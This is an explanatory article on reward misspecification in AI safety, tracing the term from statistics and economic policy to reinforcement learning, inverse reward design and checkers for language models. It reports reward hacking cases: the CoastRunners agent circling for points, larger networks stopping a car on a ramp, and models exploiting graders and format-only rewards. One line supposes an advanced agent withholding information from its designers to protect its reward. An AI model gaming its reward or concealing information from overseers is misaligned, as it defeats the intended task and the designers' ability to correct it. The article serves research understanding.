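# Reward misspecification in AI safety: where the term comes from, what it means, and how it differs from related terms

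## Where does the term "reward misspecification" come from?

In AI safety research, reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward people use to train an AI system and what they want the system to do. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. A reward function is the rule that produces this number for each outcome or action. Training pushes the agent to collect as much reward as it can over time and produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

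For some tasks the reward function is easy to write. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other position. Players protect their queens only because it helps them win, so the reward function doesn't need to mention queens. Few tasks outside games are this simple to specify. Someone who wants a robot to clean an office cares about dust, but also about the vase on the desk, the wiring, and many other things they wouldn't think of until the robot had damaged them.

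Researchers therefore distinguish the true reward, which would express everything the designer or user wants, from the proxy reward, which training uses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) writes the true reward as R* and the proxy as R̂, and defines the gap between them, for an action a in a state s, as Δ(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − R*(s,a). In practice, nobody has direct access to R*, so researchers can't simply compute the gap and correct for it.

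### Misspecification in statistics

The word "misspecification" comes from statistics, where it has a narrower meaning. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, such as "a straight line plus random noise", where each choice of slope and intercept gives one member of the family. According to *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), a model is well-specified if the distribution that generated the data is in the family, and mis-specified if it is not. The same page says there are very few situations in which anyone should believe a model is well-specified. The practical question is therefore what happens when people fit a wrong model anyway.

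Suppose that y = x² exactly, and an analyst who does not know this fits a straight line by least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest average squared error. If the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6. (The slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1, and the intercept is the average of x² minus the average of x, or 1/3 − 1/2.) The average squared error of this line is 1/180. More observations will not lower this error, because they only bring the fitted line closer to y = x − 1/6.

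If x is instead spread evenly between 1 and 2, the covariance rises to 1/4, the variance stays at 1/12, and the best line becomes y = 3x − 13/6. The analyst has sampled a different range, but the relation between x and y is the same. Each line fits its own range fairly well but predicts poorly outside it. At x = 2, the line from the lower range predicts about 1.8, while the correct value is 4.

More generally, under mild conditions, the estimate converges to the member of the family closest to the truth as the sample grows. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ m(y) log[m(y)/f(y)] dy, which is the average log ratio between the true density m and the model's density f. With normally distributed noise of constant spread, minimising this divergence is the same as least squares, so the two lines above are examples. Battey and Reid (2024), in *On the role of parameterization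 in models with a misspecified nuisance component*, trace the literature back to the statistician Cox and credit Huber, Kent and White with more rigorous treatments.

Econometricians call the best answer a wrong model can give the "pseudo-true" value. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) found that a rational decision-maker should base a decision on this value only in special cases. In their setting, the data can also provide a lower bound on how wrong a model is, but never an upper bound.

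### From the data to a person's intention

When the word "misspecification" moved from statistics to AI safety, the standard of correctness changed. Statisticians compare a model with the process that generated the data, while AI safety researchers compare a reward with what some person meant by it. The object being judged also changed, from a whole family of candidates to a single function. In AI safety, if a designer could have written the right reward but wrote a wrong one, the reward is misspecified. In statistics, choosing a bad member of a correct family is an estimation error, and the model is not misspecified.

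The change of standard matters because training data may not show what the designer intended. An agent that learns from a proxy reward gets exactly the rewards the proxy prescribes, so its record of situations, actions and rewards can look normal no matter how far the proxy is from the designer's intention.

Econometrics has a closely related problem. In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) distinguish two ways a model can be wrong. A model is statistically misspecified if it cannot reproduce the distribution of the observed data. It is econometrically misspecified if it gets the relation between the data and the quantity of interest wrong, which can happen even when it fits the data perfectly. For example, a study may assume that a treatment was assigned at random. That assumption can fail in ways that no test on the data would detect but that still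 distort the estimated effect. In the analogous case of reward misspecification, the designer's intention takes the place of the treatment effect, and the target is wrong even though everything observable is in order.

The parallel fails in one respect. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio assume that the quantity of interest has a definite value whether or not anyone can estimate it, which is reasonable for a causal effect but less clearly so for what people want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls a training objective misspecified relative to the developer's "implicitly intended goal", but concedes that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function (a consistent scoring of all outcomes). If so, "the true reward" sometimes does not fully exist.

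### Goals that economists got wrong

People misstated objectives for machines and models well before AI safety was a field. The earliest use found of "mis-specified" for a goal, rather than a model of the facts, is in the full title of Zellner (1974), *The Quality of Quantitative Economic Policy-making*, which applies the word to a policy-maker's targets and to the costs of change. The paper belongs to economic control, the use of optimisation methods to set economic policy. In this framework, which came from the economist Jan Tinbergen, a policy-maker has a criterion function that scores economic outcomes, an econometric model that predicts them, and instruments to adjust, and solves for the instrument settings that give the best score. The criterion function plays much the same role as a reward function does for an agent.

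Palash (1977), in *On the Specification of Unemployment and Inflation in the Objective Function*, tried several objective functions on a quarterly model of the US economy. Palash wrote that "an objective function should represent preferences accurately", and most of the paper describes how hard that is. A quadratic penalty on unemployment is symmetrical, so past some point it penalizes low unemployment as heavily as high unemployment, which hardly anyone intends. Quadratic and exponential penalties also shift their relative weights with the state of the economy. When the shocks of 1973–74 drove up inflation, such functions put too much weight on it, and the "optimal" policy was excessively deflationary. Palash could correct this with weights that varied over time, but the function then no longer expressed preferences alone, because its weights depended on how the economy was behaving.

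This is reward misspecification under another name, and people even find the fault in the same way, by looking at what the optimiser recommends. It is unclear whether AI researchers took the word from economists, since anyone who talks about specifying an objective could arrive at "misspecified" independently.

Work on planning under uncertainty also came close to the term. Regan (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, called the specification of reward functions "especially problematic", because stating rewards precisely takes users much time and thought. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task.) Regan proposed asking users well-chosen questions and looking for policies that do reasonably well under any reward consistent with the answers. The problem in this work is a reward that the user knows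 is incomplete.

The worry about confidently giving a machine the wrong goal goes back to at least 1960. Van Roy quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that year that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of a paper by Nate Soares on teaching values to machines, contains the warning that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Both passages describe the idea, but neither uses the noun "misspecification".

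### The wording in AI safety since 2016

The earliest AI safety text found that calls an objective "misspecified" is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda published in June 2016 (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). It mentions "misspecified objective functions" as a risk that public discussion had already linked to superintelligent agents, so the phrase was probably not new to its readers. The paper itself describes accidents in ordinary engineering terms, according to where in the process things went wrong. The designer may choose the "wrong formal objective function", or may know the right objective but find it impractical to consult often. Or the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong, through poor data or too weak a model.

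In their account, an objective is wrong if maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Like the million extra observations in the straight-line example, this condition separates out the errors that more data would not fix. They give the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because an objective that leaves out the vase in effect gives it no value.

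Six months later, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a real case in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It involved CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people understand the goal of the game to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems.

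The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

The case is instructive because the agent's high score shows that it had learned very well. If it had steered badly and also scored badly, it would simply have failed to learn. The case also shows that whether a reward is misspecified depends on what the designer wants. The game's own scoring rule is a good reward for someone who only wants points, but it became misspecified when OpenAI used it, unchanged, as a proxy for winning a race.

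Clark and Amodei wrote of cases where "you misspecify your reward function" and of "misspecified rewards". The noun phrase "reward misspecification" is first found a year later, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In that paper, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about the intended one. They credited the term "misspecified reward" to Amodei and colleagues, and called the intended reward "true" and the written one "proxy". *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which compares reward functions with contracts that cannot cover every contingency, already called the problem "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

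By 2022, the term had appeared in the title of a paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which reported experiments on how agents of differing ability exploit faulty rewards. Later that year, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cited that paper for the definition that a reward function is misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to correspond to "its designer's actual preferences". The term later appeared in teaching material. The online course *AI Safety 101* has a chapter called "Reward Misspecification" and treats the term as another name for the outer alignment problem. Van Roy's notes for a course on Markov decision processes, rather than on safety, introduce it with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold also turned his food and his daughter to gold.

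Some papers use variants of the term. "Objective misspecification" is broader, because training objectives also exist outside reinforcement learning. Amodei and colleagues had chosen "objective function" in a paper that also covered supervised learning (training on labelled examples). *Expectation Alignment* (2024) uses both "objective misspecification" and "reward misspecification". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead uses "goal misspecification", for a training objective that does not accurately capture "our intentions or values". *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) has the broadest usage. It includes the training environment and the learning algorithm in the specification, along with the reward, and counts any mistake the designer makes in implementing that specification as misspecification.

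### When something other than the reward is misspecified

Reinforcement learning papers also use the word "misspecified" for parts of the system that have nothing to do with what anybody wants. The title of Talvitie's 2018 paper, *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, is easy to misread because the model it refers to is the agent's model of its environment, which the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. A flawed model can predict situations that would never occur, and it is unclear what reward the agent should expect in them. The paper offers a way of learning rewards that takes these situations into account. Sensor errors and software bugs can also alter a reward before it reaches the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, calls this problem corruption.

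*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) places the fault in the agent's beliefs and keeps the statistical definition. An agent's set of possible world models is misspecified if, for some action, even the best model in the set has a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth greater than zero. The paper adds that the agent's own behaviour determines which data it sees. In the straight-line example, this would mean that the analyst's current line determined whether the next values of x fell between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2. Similarly, a chatbot that always flatters its users learns only how they respond to flattery. If it cannot represent the difference between approval and accuracy, the belief that best fits those responses may be one that justifies more flattery.

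Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should work on what an agent is able to believe, not only on its rewards. But their model of flattery also assumes imperfect or biased feedback from people, so it involves both a misspecified belief and a faulty reward.

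## When is a reward written by a designer misspecified?

A designer may write a reward by hand or borrow one, as OpenAI did with the boat game's score. Someone might call that reward misspecified because it differs from the true reward, because it makes the agent behave worse, or because it leads to behaviour the designer did not expect. All three are true for the boat race, but for some ordinary rewards not all of them are.

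### Different rewards, same best policy

A designer's reward can differ from the true reward without being misspecified. For example, doubling the true reward everywhere changes every nonzero value, but the policy that earned the most before still earns the most.

Designers also change rewards on purpose. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may wander for a long time before it receives one, so designers often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. This can go wrong, as it did in 1998 when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

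Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple example in which an agent moves along a row of positions. The agent gets −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for every step forward. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it does this for long enough, it gets more than the 100 it would get at the goal.

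The slides present a solution from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards when it is below 1. In the example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each position. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, so going forward and back earns −2 in total, the same as before the designer added any extra reward.

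The same cancellation happens on longer journeys. In the sum of the extra rewards, each potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the potential of the starting state. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may produce worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

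A shaped reward can thus differ from the true reward at every step and still have the same best policies, so it would be odd to call it misspecified.

### Agents that do better with the wrong reward

The shaping result is about the best policy, which many agents never find. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, therefore separates the reward the designer uses to evaluate an agent from the reward the agent learns from. The designer should choose the learning reward that leads to the behaviour scoring highest on the evaluation reward. If the agent has limits, the two rewards may differ. A chess program that can't plan far ahead may play better with a reward for taking the opponent's queen, even if its designer cares only about winning.

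Sorg tested this in a small grid world with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm was worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish was worth 1, but to catch a fish the agent had to carry a worm past several barriers without eating it. The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn this. Sorg then searched for the best reward to give the agent for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

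For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best reward in this range gave a high reward for eating worms and a large penalty for eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. Its gain over the designer's reward was small. The gain rose sharply at 26,000 steps, where the best reward switched to penalising worms so that they would not distract the agent from learning to fish. Agents trained on the designer's reward, with the most helpful constant added, did not gain from fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

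Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) found something similar in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, with an agent judged only by how much food it ate from boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open, so the agent practised opening boxes before they held any food. This agent ate more over its lifetime than one rewarded only for eating.

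These experiments suggest judging a reward by the behaviour it produces. On this view, a reward is misspecified if the agent scores lower on the true reward than it would have with another reward the designer could have chosen. Whether a reward is misspecified then depends on the agent and its environment as well as on the reward.

Awkwardly, this means that the true reward itself counts as misspecified for Sorg's slow learner. Amodei and colleagues' condition of perfect learning would avoid that result, but the reversed reward that served the slow learner best would then count as misspecified. It is probably safest to say which agent and environment a judgement of misspecification covers.

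### Behaviour the user did not expect

*Expectation Alignment* defines misspecification by what the user expects the agent to do, rather than by a true reward. An expectation is a limit on how often the agent visits certain states, such as "never enter this state" or "reach that state". The user writes a reward that would lead the agent to meet every expectation if the world were as the user understands it. The reward is misspecified if, in the agent's actual world, at least one optimal policy breaks at least one expectation.

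In the paper's example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has mixed them up. Any reward that looks right to the user therefore makes the agent press the wrong switch. The paper concludes that there may be no single "true" reward that works both in the user's understanding of the task and in reality.

The example seems to depend on how the paper defines a reward. Each reward is attached to a state and the action taken in it. The agent takes no action in an end state, so the designer can reward the agent only for pressing a switch. If the definition allowed a reward for reaching the safe state, the designer could have avoided the problem, at least in this case, by rewarding that whichever switch the agent pressed.

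The definition is still useful because it helps identify where the user went wrong. The user may be wrong about the environment, mispredict the agent's plan, or misjudge whether a plan meets their expectations. Its weakness is that the expectations can also be mistaken. If a user forbids a route because they wrongly believe it is dangerous, an agent that takes it and arrives safely has a misspecified reward by this definition. The paper also does not cover simple errors, such as bugs in the reward code.

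### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers make mistakes, an agent might do better not to take its reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea as inverse reward design. They call the designer's task the reward design problem. The designer has a true reward in mind, pictures the environment where the agent will work, and predicts how the agent would behave there under each reward the designer could write. The designer then picks a proxy reward that should lead to behaviour with a high true reward.

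The agent works backwards from the proxy. The central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the *training* environment. As a formula:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*·φ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ] )

Here M̃ is the training environment and ξ is a path through it. The vector φ(ξ) lists the path's features, such as how much grass it crosses. The weights w* and w̃ are how much each feature counts in the true reward and in the proxy, and π gives the paths an agent would probably take if it followed the proxy. The expression in square brackets is therefore the average true reward that agent would earn. β represents the designer's skill. If β is zero, every proxy is equally likely and the written reward carries no information. If β is large, the designer almost always picks one of the best proxies.

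Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward, given the proxy. Calculating it exactly is impractical because it requires working out what the agent would do under every proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations, one of which treats the agent's behaviour when trained on the proxy as expert demonstrations.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to favour dirt over grass. The training maps are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and Alice does not think about lava, which covers 5 percent of the test maps. Suppose one candidate for her true reward ignores lava and another penalises it heavily. Because the training maps contain no lava, the two candidates agree on the score of every training path. The reward Alice wrote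 therefore provides no evidence for one over the other, and the robot should remain as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

Uncertainty about the true reward protects the robot only if it also plans cautiously, so the robot sampled plausible true rewards and chose a path that did well even under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally. It also did better when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The method still helped when the robot had no "lava" feature and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer Alice's possible rewards from behaviour planned on the classifier's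 labels, which is harder because those labels are not a linear function of the raw measurements.

A robot this cautious avoids anything new, including, in the paper's example, a giant pot of gold. A deeper problem is that the formula is itself a model of the designer, so the method replaces the risk of a wrong reward with the risk of a wrong model of the person who wrote it. The formula assumes that the robot knows which environment Alice had in mind, and that her errors are random and unbiased. Suppose Alice *had* thought about lava, and gave it no penalty because the robot is fireproof. A robot that assumes she forgot about lava would take pointless detours around it.

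*Expectation Alignment* reports a test of this weakness on five kinds of grid world in which the user had false beliefs about the layout. A version of inverse reward design broke between about one and six expectations per problem on average. The paper's method, which asks the user about doubtful states, broke none and needed between one and 14 questions on average. However, the comparison left out the central probability calculation of inverse reward design, and the paper's method was given the user's exact beliefs.

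### Nine faulty rewards

Lavaland is a toy example in which the designer makes one kind of mistake. Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on how different faults in a reward affect different agents. Their four environments were the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, the response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments and sorted them into three types. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance. In an *ontological* fault, the proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as speed instead of journey time. In a fault of *scope*, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

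They trained agents on each proxy, mostly varying the size of the neural network, and scored them on the true reward.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
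| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

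True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Only one of the four misweightings lowered true reward, compared with three of the four ontological faults. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that an agent that still gets some reward for everything that matters would be less likely to give up any of it completely.

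The highway merge shows how an abrupt change can happen. Cars on a ramp have to join a busy road, and the agent controls some of the cars. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. In an invented example, nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, it slows the others a little and all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine can travel at 25, and the average speed is 22.5, so the proxy reward is higher when it stops. Over three kilometres, merging gives everyone a commute of 150 seconds. If the ramp car stops and takes an hour to finish the trip, the average commute rises to 468 seconds, even though the other nine commutes fall to 120.

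All the networks in the experiment had the same reward. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, while larger ones learned to stop the car. Someone who tested only the small networks would have had no reason to think the reward was misspecified.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between such proxies and the true reward, and found that agents often did harm even when it was clearly positive. Their most vivid example, the speed proxy in the highway merge, is their least typical because it was the only proxy they found with a negative correlation.

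Two details make the count of five less certain. The table, which compares networks of different sizes, treats the misweighting in Riverraid as harmless. But when another experiment in the same paper trained an agent for longer on a proxy of this kind, true reward rose at first and then fell, so the fault seems harmful when training time varies. In the diabetes case, the larger networks gave patients more insulin and reduced their risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money, but it would not be a failure if the true reward measured only health.

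### Mistakes and incomplete contracts

So far, misspecification has looked like an error by the designer. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that plain errors are the less interesting cases. In their comparison with contracts, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Economists accept such gaps and study how to write good incomplete contracts. The paper calls for the same attitude to rewards, and matches the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in rewards:

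- People can't think of every circumstance. In a reward, this leads to side effects such as the broken vase.
- Drafting takes effort, and so does engineering a reward. At some point people decide to stop.
- A court can't enforce a term that nobody can verify. Similarly, designers can't use a reward that no known technique can put into practice.
- Parties may leave a gap because they plan to renegotiate, or expect a court to fill it later. Designers may plan to revise a reward, or leave a third party to complete it.
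- Parties may leave gaps for strategic reasons. Designers sometimes withhold information from a learning system to help it cope with new settings, and an advanced agent might withhold information from its designers to stop them changing its reward.

The causes need different remedies. More care might have prevented the broken vase, but it won't help with a reward that nobody knows how to implement. A gap that the designer left on purpose is a problem only if the designer never revises the reward. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts, and the paper proposes research on AI systems that could use them in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade et al., 2025) extends the argument to language models. A rule against "harmful bias", for example, is incomplete because what counts as harmful depends on the context.

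The claim that misspecification is "largely unavoidable" is easiest to defend if any difference from the true reward counts as misspecification. It is less clear if only differences that worsen behaviour count, since four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm in the main comparison. How much harm a difference does depends on the agent and the setting.

### Tests and graders for language models

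Designers still write rewards by hand for language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, and a checker marks the result as correct or incorrect. The checker may be a set of software tests, a rule that compares final answers, or another language model with written instructions. The reward is meant to be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but checkers are sometimes wrong.

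*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes the probability ρ⁺ that a checker accepts a wrong answer from the probability ρ⁻ that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are otherwise random, a wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻, so the advantage of being correct shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With error rates of 10 and 20 percent, the advantage is 0.7, so the training signal is weaker but still favors correct answers. This change is harmless in the same way as doubling every reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the prediction that such noise mainly affects the speed of learning.

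Real checkers also make systematic errors, such as accepting any answer in a certain format, and a model can learn to trigger these errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that made systematic errors. Consistently rejecting certain correct answers had an effect similar to random noise, but consistently accepting certain wrong ones led to results ranging from a plateau below the best performance to complete collapse. A checker's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to train on.

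The most extreme case is a reward that checks only the format of an answer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained with such a reward to answer questions about charts. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, but its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

For open-ended tasks, designers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model uses to grade responses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models which learned to exploit the grader did worse on tests of the skill they were being trained in. Some of these models scored only slightly lower on a general benchmark, possibly because the language model judging it gave high scores to the same tricks. If so, checking one automated grader with another can miss the fault.

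In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derived the conditions under which a model's reward rises while its correctness falls. They also showed that what developers can observe during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a checker accepts. They propose auditing some of the answers separately and using the results to correct the reward. In their experiments, this partial audit reduced the accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

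## What is misspecified when the reward is learned from people?

Designers who can't write a good reward can have a system learn one from people. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the system observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people judge a system's outputs and developers fit a reward model to predict those judgements. Both methods infer what people want from what they do or say, using an assumed link between the two called a human model. If that link is wrong, the learned reward can be wrong even when every observation is accurate.

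### Good predictions and wrong values

Machine learning is good at predicting things that appear in the data. Steinhardt points out in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a model that predicts these things well can still be wrong about things that never appear in the data, such as a person's values. This risk is greatest when the model is misspecified in the statistical sense, and more data will not remove the risk.

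*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A learner that infers the goal could predict all 100 correctly, but a few small errors about the plan would make it less accurate than the first. A developer who keeps whichever learner predicts best may therefore keep the one that is wrong about the person's values.

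The main example is procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, and finishing gives her an unknown reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. If Alice were perfectly rational, she would do the task on the first day or never. Instead, she waits until the last day, as people often do with tasks they care about.

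Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on this behaviour. One modelled Alice as rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that the task was not worth the effort to her. The other learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give effort today much more weight than the same effort tomorrow, so that it always seems better to start tomorrow. This learner never gave a high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finished it on day nine, the first learner's estimate of R jumped back to about its starting value, because its model could account for the whole sequence only as noise.

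Allowing for procrastination corrects only one possible error. Someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed may want a coffee, but a learner that assumes people know everything would infer that they wanted a walk. A pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex may reveal nothing about their values, but software that labels every movement as a chosen action would treat the blow as evidence of those values.

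### Errors that standard human models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in the model of human behaviour do no harm. Let R* be the person's true reward and g the real rule that turns rewards into behaviour, so the learner observes g(R*). The learner assumes a rule f, the human model, and infers a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The human model is misspecified if f differs from g.

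They assume unlimited data and require that the observed behaviour be possible under f. The learner can therefore always find a reward that fits the data perfectly, and so cannot detect the mistake from the data. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio call this econometric misspecification.

The results cover the three most common human models in IRL and depend on how accurate the learned reward must be.

| Human model | Assumption | Errors tolerated if the best policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the ranking of all policies must be right |
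|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | People always take a best action | None | None (even a correct model can't recover the ranking) |
| Boltzmann rationality | Better actions are exponentially more likely, with strength β | Any, as long as the best actions are the most likely and every action is possible | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | People maximise reward plus a weighted bonus for acting randomly | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight only |

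A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can therefore misjudge how careless someone is and still find the best policies. With Alice, it can get the best policies wrong, because on most days she is most likely to wait when the best action is to work.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. The earlier result on reward shaping explains the problem with discounting. In a constructed example, place X has a potential of 100, everywhere else has 0, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Shaping then adds 90 for entering X and −10 for every later step spent there. Discounted at 0.9, the later steps add up to −90, so the total is zero and the learner cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward includes these amounts. If the person's discount factor is actually 0.91, the total is about −11. With a potential of a million,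 the amounts would still cancel at 0.9, but the error at 0.91 would be 10,000 times larger.

The 2023 paper treats a learned reward as either right or wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the error can reach 0.5, and rewards that far apart are largely unrelated. The error can also reach 0.5 if the assumed effects of actions are slightly wrong.

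Skalse and Abate also proved that the error in the learned reward can be as large as possible even when the difference in behaviour is tiny. Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers coffee, at least under Boltzmann rationality, but their rewards are opposites. Confusing the two would matter very little to either person, which suggests that the scale is sometimes too severe. They acknowledge that other measures of distance might allow weaker guarantees.

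It is hard to learn both the reward and the human model from the same data. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both from one data set. For example, someone who always orders coffee may love it and choose what they like most, or hate it and choose what they like least.

### When better human models help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also proved that a human model can be almost right everywhere and still lead to a very wrong reward, but their proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

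They then showed that the error is limited under an extra condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. The reward depends on unknown numbers θ, and the learner's estimate θ̃ satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

Here θ* is the true value, D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so it is worth improving human models. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

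Experiments by Hong and colleagues supported the hopeful result. In grid worlds, simulated people overestimated their control over where they moved or gave too little weight to later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad, ten real people tended to crash before they moved far enough sideways, because they misjudged gravity. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they played. Its inference became more accurate as the researchers changed its human model from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played.

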